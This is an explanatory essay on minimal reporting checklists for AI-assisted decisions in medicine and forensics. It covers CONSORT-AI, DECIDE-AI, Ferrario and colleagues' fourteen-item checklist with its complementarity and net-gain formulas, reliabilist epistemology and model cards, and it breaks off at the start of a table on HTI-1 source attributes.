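# Minimal reporting checklists for AI-assisted decisions: documenting the protocol, performance, monitoring and updates

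## AI-assisted decisions and the records kept about them

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes, or answers for, after receiving an AI system's output on the case. A radiologist makes one when she looks at a mammogram, sees a program's assessment of it and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. So does a forensic examiner who uses speaker-recognition software to compare two voice recordings, or a benefits officer who turns down a claim that a scoring system marked as doubtful. The affected person is the patient, defendant or claimant. The developer is the body that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the hospital, laboratory or agency that uses it to make decisions.

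The outcomes of AI-assisted decisions depend on the system, how people consult it, and what changes after launch. Several groups have therefore proposed minimal reporting checklists, short lists of the facts that any adequate record of the process must contain.

The words "or answers for" make the definition broad. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed 1,230 suspicious lesions through one British hospital trust's service, starting in November 2024. A dermatologist independently reviewed the AI's assessment of 519 of them before the patient went home or on to an appointment. The other 711 had no such review, and the patient next saw a dermatologist in person, with the AI's diagnosis already on file. The trust answers for both routes, but a record that mentioned only "AI with dermatologist oversight" would not show which one was used.

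### One model, seventeen workflows

The interaction protocol is the set of rules for when and how the person sees the AI output, what happens when the person and the AI disagree, and how the final decision is made. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) hold the task, the AI and the protocol fixed when they define a process whose reliability can be assessed. By that definition, a clinic that changes its protocol has a new process, even if the model stays the same.

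Breast screening shows how much this can matter. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial program on the mammograms of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. In the routine service, two people read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The program gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score passes a chosen threshold. The researchers specified 17 ways of fitting the program into the service before they collected any data.

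The researchers ran one of the 17 workflows live. The human readers finished their routine work without seeing the AI's output. When the AI recommended a recall and the human readers had not, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the suspicious regions outlined. These 1,345 reviews led to 55 more recalls and the detection of 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Recalls rose by 11.3% and reading work by 6%. The researchers also used the same data to simulate a workflow in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first. Reading work would have fallen by 44% and recalls by 5.8%, but the service would have missed one cancer that double reading caught.

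Some of that contrast comes from the threshold, which differed between the two workflows. Two of the workflows that combined both ideas allow a cleaner comparison, because they used identical thresholds and differed in only one rule. One let the AI replace the second reader only when the first reader and the AI agreed on "no recall", while the other also allowed this when they agreed on "recall". Recalls went down under the narrower rule. They went up under the wider one because a woman goes straight to further tests when the first reader and the AI agree on recall, with no second person to disagree.

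These triage results are simulations that assume readers would behave the same if a machine replaced a colleague, as De Vries and colleagues acknowledge. The January 2026 meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reports a wider range of changes in recalls for programmes that used AI as an independent reader, from 20% fewer to 90% more, depending partly on how each programme settled disagreements. Those programmes also used different tools. The Scottish comparison is better evidence about protocols because it used the same model and the same women throughout.

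### An invented skin clinic

In a hypothetical example, a skin clinic has 1,000 photographs of lesions, each benign or malignant. Each photograph has a reference outcome, a later or independent finding, such as a laboratory result, used to judge whether a decision was right. Clinicians working alone are wrong on 120 photographs, the AI alone is wrong on 100, and clinicians and the AI together, under the clinic's present protocol, are wrong on 85.

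The 85 errors are part of the clinic's joint performance, which is how often, and in what way, the final decisions of person and AI together are right or wrong. The type of error matters because the same total could consist of 80 needless excisions and 5 missed melanomas, or of 5 needless excisions and 80 missed melanomas.

Complementarity is the case where person and AI together make fewer errors than either makes alone. Ferrario and colleagues write it as a condition on three error measures taken over the same set of cases:

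L(together) < min { L(person), L(AI) }

In the clinic, the combined figure of 0.085 is lower than both the AI's 0.10 and the clinicians' 0.12, so the condition holds. The margin is 15 photographs over the AI alone, the better of the two, and 35 over the clinicians alone.

Suppose that the clinicians and the AI are both wrong on 40 photographs. Then only the clinicians are wrong on 80, only the AI is wrong on 60, and the two disagree on 140 in all. Always following the AI gives 100 errors, and always following the clinician gives 120. The clinic makes 85 because its staff settle 95 of the 140 disagreements correctly, which leaves 45 errors in addition to the 40 shared ones. Some of the disagreements end in an override, a final decision that departs from the AI output. As long as the clinic accepts every verdict on which both agree, no protocol can bring the errors below 40.

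*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) covers 8,723 clinical judgments in six settings. In all six, clinicians assisted by the model did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone.

Using AI also has an interaction cost, which is the time, staff or money spent consulting, checking and documenting its output. This can be modest. In the Scottish study, a team member timed the extra reviews with a stopwatch, and 63% took half a minute or less. But the clinic's 15 photographs would look less impressive if each had taken a day of a dermatologist's time.

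### Four kinds of record

People who want facts of this sort on paper can turn to four quite different documents.

| Record | Who writes it | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reporting guideline | An expert panel writes the list; researchers report against it | Once, when they write up a study | Journal editors, reviewers and readers |
| Model card | The developer | At release, and ideally with each new version | Buyers and users of the model |
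| Legal technical file | The developer | Before the system goes on the market, with later revisions | Regulators |
| Deployment checklist | The deployer, with material from the developer | Before launch, and again after changes | Staff, overseers and affected persons |

A model card is a short standard document describing an AI model's purpose, data, performance and limits. US rules on health software have drawn on the idea. A model card for the skin clinic's AI would include an error rate comparable to the 100, though the developer probably measured it on other photographs. It could not include the 85, because the developer does not know how this clinic's staff use the output.

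The legal technical file is a longer document that developers must keep by law. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists what it must contain for high-risk systems. Ferrario and colleagues cite the annex's provision on monitoring after launch as a sign that lawmakers already consider more than a single test.

A deployment checklist describes the system in the setting where people use it. Ferrario and colleagues offer one with fourteen items and suggest that designers deliver it with the system. This seems a little optimistic, because a designer can write down the protocol, but only the clinic knows which of its staff have been trained or how many hours they spend on second opinions.

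### What CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI cover

Medicine has the most developed research guidelines, and two of them deal directly with people using AI.

CONSORT is a long-standing checklist for reports of randomised trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) created CONSORT-AI by adding 14 items for trials of AI to the 2010 version, as described in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. They surveyed 103 experts and other stakeholders on 29 candidate items, then kept those that won at least 80% of the votes at a meeting of 31 people.

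Two of the 14 items directly concern human–AI interaction. Under item 5(iv), authors state whether people helped prepare the AI's input and what expertise they needed. For example, a pathologist may choose which region of a slide the program analyses. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether an error came from the program or from a person who departed from the instructions. Under item 5(vi), authors explain how the output contributed to decisions. In Liu and colleagues' skin-cancer example, if the system gives a percentage likelihood, the report should state what the clinician does with it, such as excising the lesion when the diagnosis is positive and the probability exceeds 80%. Authors should also report any difference between how people were meant to decide and how they did.

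That is a fair description of an interaction protocol, but the performance figures could still be incomplete. A trial that compared the skin clinic's clinicians with and without the AI would yield figures like 120 and 85. The trial report could omit the 100 for the AI alone and still comply, provided it explained under item 19 why the AI's errors had not been analysed. Readers would then learn that the AI helped the clinicians, but could not tell whether the clinicians improved on the AI's performance alone.

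DECIDE-AI, published by a separate expert group in 2022, is for an earlier stage, the small studies in which clinicians first use a system on real patients and its output can affect their care. It has 17 AI-specific items, divided into 28 subitems, and 10 generic ones. It covers what users do in considerably more detail. Researchers describe how they recruited and trained the users, what the output looked like, when in the workflow it arrived, and who made the final decision and how. In the results, they report how closely users followed the intended procedure, how often users agreed with the AI, any overrides and the reasons for them, and cases where users changed their minds because of the AI. One item covers learning curves, but a team that did not study them can satisfy it by saying so and giving a reason. The panel left out users' trust in the system and the interpretability of its output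 because there was no accepted way to measure either.

DECIDE-AI, however, has looser requirements for error counts than CONSORT-AI. A comparison group is optional, because these early studies are usually too small to establish a benefit, and the AI's own accuracy may come from earlier laboratory work. The skin clinic could publish a complete DECIDE-AI report that included the count of 85, left out the comparison count of 120, and gave an AI error rate measured on somebody else's photographs.

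### After the study ends

Both guidelines are also limited because the system stays in use after the study ends, and better items would not change that. The clinic's figure of 85 applies to one version of the AI, one group of clinicians and one batch of photographs. A year later, family doctors may be sending pictures from newer phones, and staff may have stopped looking hard at lesions that the AI calls benign. Such unplanned changes in cases, data or user behaviour are called drift if they make the earlier performance figures unreliable. The clinic may also have made an update, which is a deliberate change to the model, its threshold, its interface or the interaction protocol. After drift or an update, somebody would need to test joint performance again, which is called revalidation, but a journal article's author has no duty to do so.

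During the Scottish study, the screening service paused changes to its mammography machines because earlier work indicated that new hardware or software could affect the AI. Even so, the AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in older data from the same site. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the difference was due to either chance or a software change on the machines before the study began. The vendor had advised recalibration, but time and governance constraints prevented it. No screening service can pause equipment changes permanently. The study was also published before three years of follow-up could reveal the cancers that both the readers and the AI had missed, so the reference outcome was incomplete.

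CONSORT-AI excludes systems that keep learning from new data, which were discussed at length during its development, because real examples in healthcare were lacking. The discussion that accompanies the checklist calls it vital to document software changes by version and to have a robust plan for surveillance after deployment, but the checklist items themselves cover version changes during the trial, much as DECIDE-AI covers modifications during the study.

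No revision of either guideline seems to have come out by late 2026. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has, however, replaced the 2010 version of the parent checklist. According to NDORMS, a medical research department at Oxford University, the new list has 30 items and includes material from four earlier extensions. The AI extension is not one of the four, so anyone reporting an AI trial now has to match items numbered for the old list to the new one.

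New reporting guidelines mainly cover generative AI. *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, by Huo, Collins and colleagues, describes three of them, which cover chatbots that give health advice, medical uses of language models, and papers that researchers write with AI help. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* followed in February 2026. *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs*, part of the EQUATOR Network's international register, includes a 2026 entry for AI in gastrointestinal endoscopy. All of these are for people writing up research.

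So a deployer who wants a record for the years after the study must look elsewhere, and there is little agreement on what that record should contain. Some want the skin clinic to report all three error counts and the protocol that produced the 85. Others would ask the developer to document the product properly and leave its use to the clinic's judgment, or would require even less because paperwork is also a burden. A third group thinks none of this will happen reliably unless the law requires it. Still others distrust lists of facts altogether and prefer an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

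Much of the disagreement is about facts. Does the interaction protocol change results often enough to justify including it in a minimal record? Can an ordinary clinic measure the AI's performance on its own cases when reference outcomes arrive late or not at all? What should the clinic monitor after launch, and which updates require revalidation? Another question is who should see which parts of the record, since a regulator and a patient may need very different ones. Any proposal for a new checklist also has to consider whether people complete the existing ones, and whether doing so changes how they work.

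## The case for reporting on the person and the AI together

The skin clinic's patients cannot check the verdicts they receive. A woman who goes home with a benign result has not seen the AI's output, does not know whether the dermatologist looked at it before or after forming a view, and could not interpret the photograph herself. The clinic's manager and the health regulator can demand documents, but they did not see the decision being made either. Ferrario and colleagues base their case for a joint record on the position of these outsiders. They ask when an outsider is justified in accepting a decision that a person made with an AI's help, and answer that it depends on whether the process behind the decision is reliable. Their fourteen-item checklist sets out the evidence an outsider would need to judge that.

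Ferrario and colleagues argue that an AI that predicts poorly by itself can still contribute to a reliable process if the protocol limits its influence, and that a very good AI used by untrained people can leave the process fragile. On this view, a record of the AI alone or of the clinician alone can mislead. If one clinic has a mediocre AI but sends every doubtful output to a second reviewer, and another has an excellent AI but untrained staff, a patient who compared only the two model cards might well choose the wrong clinic.

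### Computational reliabilism

The idea of reliability here comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a bus in daylight is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about optics. Computational reliabilism extends this to beliefs that people form with the help of computers. Juan Durán, the third author of the checklist paper, developed it with Nico Formanek for computer simulations and later applied it to machine learning.

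The main competing view, transparency, is that people should believe an algorithm's output when somebody can show how the algorithm reached it. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) objects that showing this is often impossible, because nobody can survey all the functions, variables and data that led to a given output. He compares algorithms to microscopes. Scientists trust a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can reject a bad observation.

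Ferrario and colleagues apply the theory to a person and an AI working under a fixed protocol. By their definition, a third party is justified in believing that the joint output is adequate for the task if and only if a reliable interaction produced it. An interaction is reliable if it usually gives adequate results on the kinds of cases people use it for. Because reliability is a tendency and comes in degrees, one missed melanoma does not show that the interaction is unreliable, but a long run of them would.

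Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán looks for reliability indicators, which fall into three families:

- Technical performance. For a person and an AI together, this includes the joint error rate, how often people catch the AI's mistakes, and how stable the results are over time.
- Fit with the field's standards. The task has to make sense, the data have to suit it, and the balance between missed cases and false alarms has to be one that the profession accepts.
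- Social and institutional practice. This covers the training, supervision, incident reporting and version control that keep a process reliable after launch.

A face classifier shows why Durán wants more than the technical family. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from other people. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing its classifications, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances and no accepted science links it to facial features. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) also points out that law enforcement supplied the photographs of criminals while the others came from the web,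 so the network may have learned to recognise two kinds of photograph.

Institutional practice matters for similar reasons. Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to radiation overdoses. Durán faults the poor testing of the software, the cryptic error messages and the operators' lack of training in how to respond to them. He also suspects that a system can be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. This is a reason for each deployer to keep a record of its own setting.

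### What complementarity is evidence for

Complementarity belongs to the technical family. Ferrario and colleagues treat it as strong evidence that a process is reliable, but not as a requirement. If the AI never made a mistake, no team could outperform it, yet a clinic that always followed it would be perfectly reliable. They also accept that human–AI teams on average fall short of complementarity.

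Complementarity is not enough either, because it only means that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. If the skin clinic's staff and its AI were each wrong on half the photographs, and together they were wrong on 40%, the clinic would have achieved complementarity but would still be too inaccurate to stay open. Ferrario and colleagues give a less extreme example. Jack, a mathematics student, uses a free chatbot for his exercises. He catches many of its errors by checking its steps against textbooks, and it sometimes catches his. The pair does better than either alone, but nobody has validated the chatbot for mathematics and no institution backs it. Ferrario and colleagues rate the whole process as having low reliability, so a classmate who copies Jack's homework has some reason to accept the answers, but not a very good one.

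The clinic can calculate complementarity only once it has reference outcomes, and by then the patient has gone home. For her, complementarity on earlier cases can only be part of a track record, and its value depends on whether the protocol, the AI and the cases are still much the same.

### The fourteen items

The checklist turns the three families into things that somebody can write down. In the table, "technical", "standards" and "practice" stand for the families.

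| Item | What it records | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and conditions of use | Intended use, cases inside and outside it, assumptions about the setting, and when staff must set the AI aside or refer the case upward | Standards, practice |
| Interaction protocol | How the person consults the AI and uses its output, how they handle disagreement, when a second reviewer steps in, and how the final decision comes about | Technical, practice |
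| User competence | Who may use the system, what training they get and how often, how the deployer checks their skills, and which known failures the training covers | Practice |
| Performance | Error measures for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together | Technical |
| Complementarity evidence | Whether complementarity occurred, how large the gross and net gains were, and how stable they are over time | Technical |
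| Interaction cost | The cost and its unit, what it includes, and how the deployer estimated it | Practice |
| Efficient complementarity | Whether the net gain is positive, the gain per unit of cost, the threshold λ, how the institution chose λ, and how often it reviews the choice | Technical, practice |
| Uncertainty discipline | When an uncertain prediction triggers human review, and how staff communicate uncertainty and act on it | Technical, standards |
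| Epistemic validity | Why the prediction target, the labels and the input features suit the purpose of the decision | Standards |
| Update and drift management | Versions, the events that trigger remodelling or a new evaluation, and how users learn of changes | Practice |
| Monitoring and accountability | Tracking after launch, incident reports, audits, and who is responsible | Practice |
| Subgroup performance | Accuracy, errors and calibration (how well stated probabilities match outcomes) for relevant groups, for the person, the AI and the two together | Technical |
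| Fairness of the target | The chosen fairness criterion and the reasons for it, how labels and features fare under it, and any trade-off with accuracy | Standards |
| Fairness audits and governance | How often audits take place, what happens when they find a disparity, who answers for it, and how staff report incidents | Practice |

The performance row is probably the most valuable. Unlike CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI, it requires all three of the skin clinic's error counts, so readers could work out whether the AI and the clinicians each helped, and by how much.

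Institutional practice appears in eight of the fourteen rows, technical performance in six and the field's standards in four. Many of the practice entries are promises, such as "dermatologists attend yearly training on the system", which would stay on the form even if the training lost its funding. An error count, by contrast, is a result that somebody else could check against the case files.

### Gross gain, net gain and λ

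By the definition of complementarity, an improvement of one photograph in a thousand counts as much as an improvement of fifty. Ferrario and colleagues therefore add a measure of size:

gross gain = min { L(person), L(AI) } − L(together)

L is the loss, which for the skin clinic is the share of photographs given a wrong verdict. The lower of 0.120 and 0.100 is 0.100, so the gross gain is 0.100 − 0.085 = 0.015.

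A second formula takes account of the interaction cost:

net gain = gross gain − λ × cost

λ (lambda) is the smallest reduction in error that an institution demands for each unit of effort. Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity efficient if the net gain is positive, or equivalently if the gross gain per unit of effort is greater than λ.

Suppose consulting the AI and settling disagreements takes the clinic an average of 1.5 minutes per photograph, or 1,500 minutes for the whole batch. This avoids 15 errors compared with using the AI alone, so the clinic spends 100 minutes for each error avoided. Whether this is a good use of time depends on λ.

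| λ, per minute | Most minutes the clinic would spend to avoid one error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 125 | 0.015 − 0.012 = +0.003 |
| 0.012 | 83 | 0.015 − 0.018 = −0.003 |

The clinic's work is the same in both rows. Ferrario and colleagues therefore consider an efficiency claim hard to interpret unless the institution reports and justifies its λ. They offer three ways to set λ.

An institution can take λ from an internal policy. If the clinic already has a rule to add a minute of expert review only when this lowers the error rate by at least 0.01, its λ is 0.01 per minute. This is the simplest method, though somebody still has to explain where the rule came from.

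The institution can also borrow from decisions others have already made. Health economists have thresholds for how much a health service should pay for a quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health or its equivalent). A hospital could convert such a threshold into missed cases avoided per staff-hour. A forensic laboratory could start from existing methods for weighing stronger evidence against delay to an investigation.

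Finally, the institution can set λ through structured consultation with experts, affected people and oversight bodies, and keep a written rationale that auditors can examine. Ferrario and colleagues suggest this for high-stakes uses where people's acceptance of the system is part of its reliability. It would be the slowest method, and the time spent on it is presumably an interaction cost.

### Averages, totals and training days

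The formulas need correction before use. Ferrario and colleagues describe the cost as a total over the whole dataset, but the losses they mention, such as mean squared error, are usually averages. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) defines the loss as an average per case.

Combining an error rate per case with a total time gives absurd results. With a total of 1,500 minutes and λ at 0.008, the clinic's net gain would be 0.015 − 12 = −11.985, although an error rate cannot change by more than 1. The gain per minute would be 0.00001. If the clinic kept going until it had 10,000 photographs, with the same performance and the same 1.5 minutes each, the gain per minute would fall to 0.000001, and the clinic would look ten times less efficient only because it had kept records for longer. Using minutes per case, as in the worked example,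 or totals for both errors and minutes avoids this problem.

Some staff time, such as initial training, does not grow with the number of cases, so the record also needs to include the period over which the deployer spreads it. If the clinic spends 20 staff-hours on training, this adds 1.2 minutes per case over 1,000 photographs, and at λ = 0.008 the net gain falls from +0.003 to about −0.007. Over 10,000 photographs, it adds 0.12 minutes per case, and the net gain is +0.002.

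### Should a hospital set a high λ?

Ferrario and colleagues associate high values of λ, which give interaction time more weight, with high-risk institutions such as hospitals, and low values with training or low-stakes settings. This seems at best partly right, because a high λ means that the institution will give up only a few minutes to avoid an error, even though errors in a hospital can kill people.

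The confusion arises because λ combines two prices:

λ = value of one minute of staff time ÷ value of avoiding one error

In a hospital, the value of a clinician's minute and the value of avoiding an error can both be high. Suppose a dermatologist's minute is worth £3 and the clinic would pay £250 to avoid an average error. Then λ is 0.012 and the clinic's use of the AI is inefficient. If the errors are mostly missed melanomas and the clinic would pay £5,000 to avoid one, λ drops to 0.0006 and the net gain is +0.014. A severe shortage of dermatologists would raise λ again, because other patients are waiting for the same minutes. The health-economics method works this way, so Ferrario and colleagues' advice on setting λ is hard to reconcile with their remark about hospitals. Reporting the two prices separately would be better, since people can argue about them more easily than about a figure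 like 0.0006.

### Compared with what?

Gross gain compares the team with the better of the person and the AI, which is the AI in the skin clinic. But the clinic may not intend, or be permitted, to let the AI decide alone. Its alternative is then its clinicians without the AI, and the team's gain over them is 0.120 − 0.085 = 0.035. After a deduction for the 1.5 minutes, the net gain is +0.023 at the lower λ and +0.017 at the higher one, so the disagreement about λ no longer affects whether there is a net gain.

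The cost looks too small if the clinic could hand the task to the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues' examples of costs are second opinions, audits, documentation and lost throughput, but not the person's ordinary working time, which the clinic would save by using only the AI. If a dermatologist looks at each photograph for five minutes before opening the AI's verdict, the relevant cost is 6.5 minutes per case. At λ = 0.008, the net gain is then 0.015 − 0.052 = −0.037. A record that gives only the net gain would not show this choice of comparison, which is another reason to value the three raw error counts.

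Counting every error equally can also mislead. Suppose the AI's 100 errors are 95 needless excisions and 5 missed melanomas, and the team's 85 are 70 needless excisions and 15 missed melanomas. If a missed melanoma is ten times as bad as a needless excision, the AI's weighted loss is 0.145 per case and the team's is 0.220, so the team no longer shows complementarity. The checklist accepts any measure of error that suits the task, but the clinic has to choose a sensible one.

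The philosopher Paul Humphreys raises a related objection to reliabilism in general, arguing that an egregious error damages an algorithm's reliability however rarely it occurs. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) is a reply to this objection. Whoever is right, a clinic can easily list its worst errors alongside its average performance.

Ferrario has since proposed a much stricter definition of complementarity. The usual definition compares the team's average loss with that of the better agent, either the person or the AI. The stricter one compares it with the average loss from taking the better of the two agents' answers on each case. In one of Ferrario's examples, the better agent has an average loss of 2 and the team has an average loss of 1. This counts as complementarity under the usual definition, even though on every case one of the agents had a better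 answer than the team gave. Ferrario considers both definitions legitimate but recommends the stricter one where individual errors matter, including in medical diagnosis and judicial decisions.

The skin clinic does badly by this standard. Its clinicians and AI are both wrong on 40 photographs, so the benchmark is 0.040 and the gain is 0.040 − 0.085 = −0.045. Ferrario proves that choosing between the available answers cannot beat the best of them, so the gain can never be positive as long as the clinic picks one of the two verdicts on each photograph. With only two possible verdicts, one is right whenever the clinicians and AI disagree, and perfect choices would bring the gain to zero. The figure would therefore be useless as a pass mark. But the clinic can use it to see that its staff settled 45 of the 140 disagreements wrongly, which is more useful for improving the protocol than knowing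 that they made 15 fewer errors than the AI.

### A forensic laboratory that does not chase the gain

Ferrario and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case where complementarity is hardly worth pursuing. A laboratory compares short, noisy recordings of robbery calls with police interviews of suspects. Its speaker-recognition software produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the recorded speech is if the same person is speaking in both recordings than if two different people are. The software is very reliable under the conditions it was validated for, including recording length, language and the absence of strong voice disguise. Clarice, a certified examiner, checks the quality of each recording, looks for artefacts and documents her assessment for court.

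Clarice is highly accurate too, and within the validated conditions she and the software usually agree, so together they do only slightly better than the better of the two. Each extra round of checking takes her time and produces paperwork that has to be defended under cross-examination, which slows investigations and adds to the courts' backlog. The laboratory therefore welcomes complementarity when it takes little extra work but does not try to maximise it. It relies instead on institutional practice, including peer review, proficiency tests, version control and rules on when to give no result. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that a process like this can be highly reliable even though the gains from complementarity are small.

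The argument is plausible, but the example gives no error rates or times for the laboratory, so nobody can calculate the net gain. The example also leaves out a difficulty in real speaker comparison. Durán and colleagues explain that the examiner has to choose recordings of known speakers that resemble the case in conditions such as background noise and the type of phone line, using some to calibrate the software and others to test it. If the examiner overlooks a relevant condition, the likelihood ratio may be too high or too low.

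In that workflow, the AI's performance cannot be fully separated from the examiner's, because the AI's output depends on the examiner's choices. Unlike CONSORT-AI, the fourteen-item list has no item on how people prepared the AI's input, although a deployer could reasonably include this under the protocol.

Given examples like this one, Ferrario and colleagues warn regulators and institutions against making complementarity a compliance target. They expect organisations to optimise a relative, yes-or-no measure and neglect the rest of the process. If the skin clinic's AI alone had been wrong on 115 photographs instead of 100, and the team had still made 85 errors, the gross gain would have doubled to 0.030 without any benefit to patients. If the clinic adopted a new AI that was wrong on only 70 photographs, and staff always followed its verdict, complementarity would disappear even though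 the team would make 15 fewer errors. Ferrario and colleagues want regulators to collect evidence from monitoring, incident reports and documented updates, and to tighten the permitted use where gains are small or fragile.

### Objections to the theory

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three objections to the underlying theory, and Ferrario and colleagues answer each of them briefly.

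One objection is that good software engineering, respected experts and regular audits may all be signs of quality, but it is unclear how they justify a particular output, or which of them does. Ferrario and colleagues reply that they require ample indicators from all three families, set out in a checklist where people can contest them. This adds evidence but doesn't explain how to combine it. Durán admits that the theory has no complete account of how to weigh indicators or what to do when they conflict. Durán and colleagues also warn of a "tyranny of the few", where one or two available indicators determine the judgment because the others are missing. If two clinics both completed the checklist, one with better error rates and the other with better supervision, the theory gives no way to rank them.

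Alvarado also considers a computational system's internal features indispensable to judging its reliability. Ferrario and colleagues do not deny that these features matter, but treat access to them as one contribution among many, and often an optional one. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), who are also sympathetic to reliabilism, argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that independent certifiers need more than that. They need a "construction model", which lists the system's main elements and design choices, the problems its developers foresee and the measures they have taken against them. Without it, certifiers would have little idea what kinds of errors to expect. The fourteen items include reasons for the choice of labels and features but no description of how the AI works, so the checklist would need to be accompanied by something like a model card.

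The remaining objection is that people who see a system only from the outside find it hard to diagnose its errors. Ferrario and colleagues point to monitoring, escalation and control of updates, which they expect to make failures detectable and correctable. This partly answers the objection. If the skin clinic's errors rise from 85 to 110, monitoring will show the increase, and the version history may show that the vendor changed the model in March. If the version is the same, the clinic still has to find out whether the cause is new phones, different patients or tired staff, and it may need the developer's help.

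The definition also makes it less than obvious what a checklist could add, because a patient is justified whenever the process is in fact reliable, even if nobody has documented it. Such accounts are called externalist because what justifies a belief may lie outside the believer's awareness. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario's earlier reliabilist account, acknowledges that it shares the limitations of other externalist theories.

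Schmidt and Blatt distinguish between a process being reliable and a person having reasons to think it is, and argue that responsible use of computers requires both. A checklist supplies the reasons, but they think that in practice most users and affected people could not assess the technical evidence themselves and would have to depend on certifiers who can.

Reliability varies with the user. When a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take the door as certain, while somebody who knows the system's limits will look again. This supports the checklist's row on user competence. It also means that the clinic's figure of 85 depends on its present staff as much as on its AI.

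Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes. The checklist has no row for such a standard, so the clinic would report that it is wrong on 85 photographs in 1,000, and that this is fewer than the AI alone, without having to state what error rate it would consider unacceptable.

### Is fourteen the minimum?

Ferrario and colleagues call the list intentionally minimal and regard any claim to justification without these basics as underspecified. But many of its fourteen rows contain several requirements. By a rough count, a deployer would have to supply fifty separate facts, from the content of training courses to the schedule for reviewing λ.

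Some of these are redundant. The net gain appears under both complementarity evidence and efficient complementarity, and readers can calculate every other figure in those two rows from the three error rates, the cost per case and λ. Fairness audits overlap with monitoring, which already includes audits. The list has no row for how many cases the error rates come from, or for how often staff override the AI. Ferrario and colleagues mention documenting overrides in their discussion of institutional practice, so its absence from the list may be an oversight.

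The forensic laboratory is perhaps the best argument for a shorter list. If its reliability depends on validated scope, peer review and proficiency tests, and it has good reasons not to pursue complementarity, a formal consultation on the value of λ would take up more of the examiners' scarce time for little benefit. The rows on efficiency could apply only to deployers who claim that the combination of person and AI is worth its cost.

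The checklist is also untested. Ferrario and colleagues derived it from a philosophical theory, without the kind of survey and vote used to develop CONSORT-AI. Their paper contains no completed checklist and no trial in a working clinic, laboratory or office. The forensic laboratory and Jack's homework are illustrations without data, as is a third example, about a dermatologist who attends courses on AI and works at a clinic with regular audits. These examples help explain the theory, but they do not show how long the checklist takes to complete, whether two people would fill it in the same way, or whether reading it would help a patient or regulator judge the process.

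## The case for reporting on the AI product, and the case against requiring it

A clinic choosing an AI system can't yet report how well its staff perform with it, because they have never used it. Nearly everything the clinic can learn at that stage is about the product, and most of it comes from the developer. A record could therefore sensibly begin with a product document such as a model card. Some people would end the record there and leave the clinic to decide how its staff use the output.

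The developer knows things that the clinic cannot discover by testing. Given enough photographs and reference outcomes, the skin clinic can count the AI's 100 errors for itself, but testing won't show that the developer left blurred photographs out of the training data, or that an earlier trial at another clinic went badly. The California Department of Justice (2026) found this problem in an inquiry it opened in 2022 into the commercial decision tools hospitals use. Many hospitals replied that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that vendors kept important information behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this had reduced bias.

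A shared document also saves time. Suppose 300 hospitals buy the same sepsis alert, and each spends ten hours getting the facts about its training and testing from the vendor. Together they spend 3,000 hours on information that the vendor could write down once in perhaps 100. If all vendors use the same headings, a hospital can compare two products by reading their cards side by side. Joint error counts from two other hospitals are much harder to compare, because the staff, patients and protocols differ as well as the AI.

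Even one line in such a document can matter. The California letter describes a tool that hospitals and insurers across the US used to pick patients for extra care. It used predicted healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the tool underestimated their needs, as Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019. A buyer who read "output: predicted cost" on a card would have had good reason to question the tool before using it.

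### From model cards to 31 source attributes

The usual format comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues published in 2019. They proposed nine headings, covering topics such as intended use, training data, test data, results and caveats, and wanted developers to break the results down by group. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, showed that when the program judged someone to be smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference.

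These cards were voluntary, but the US government later required something similar for part of the health software market. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies health-record software. Vendors don't have to seek certification, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score, to make 31 "source attributes" of the tool available to users. The rule also requires developers to apply risk management to these tools.

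The regulation groups the 31 attributes under nine headings. The table's last column shows what a reader would still not know about the people using the tool.

| Subject | Attributes | What the developer describes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
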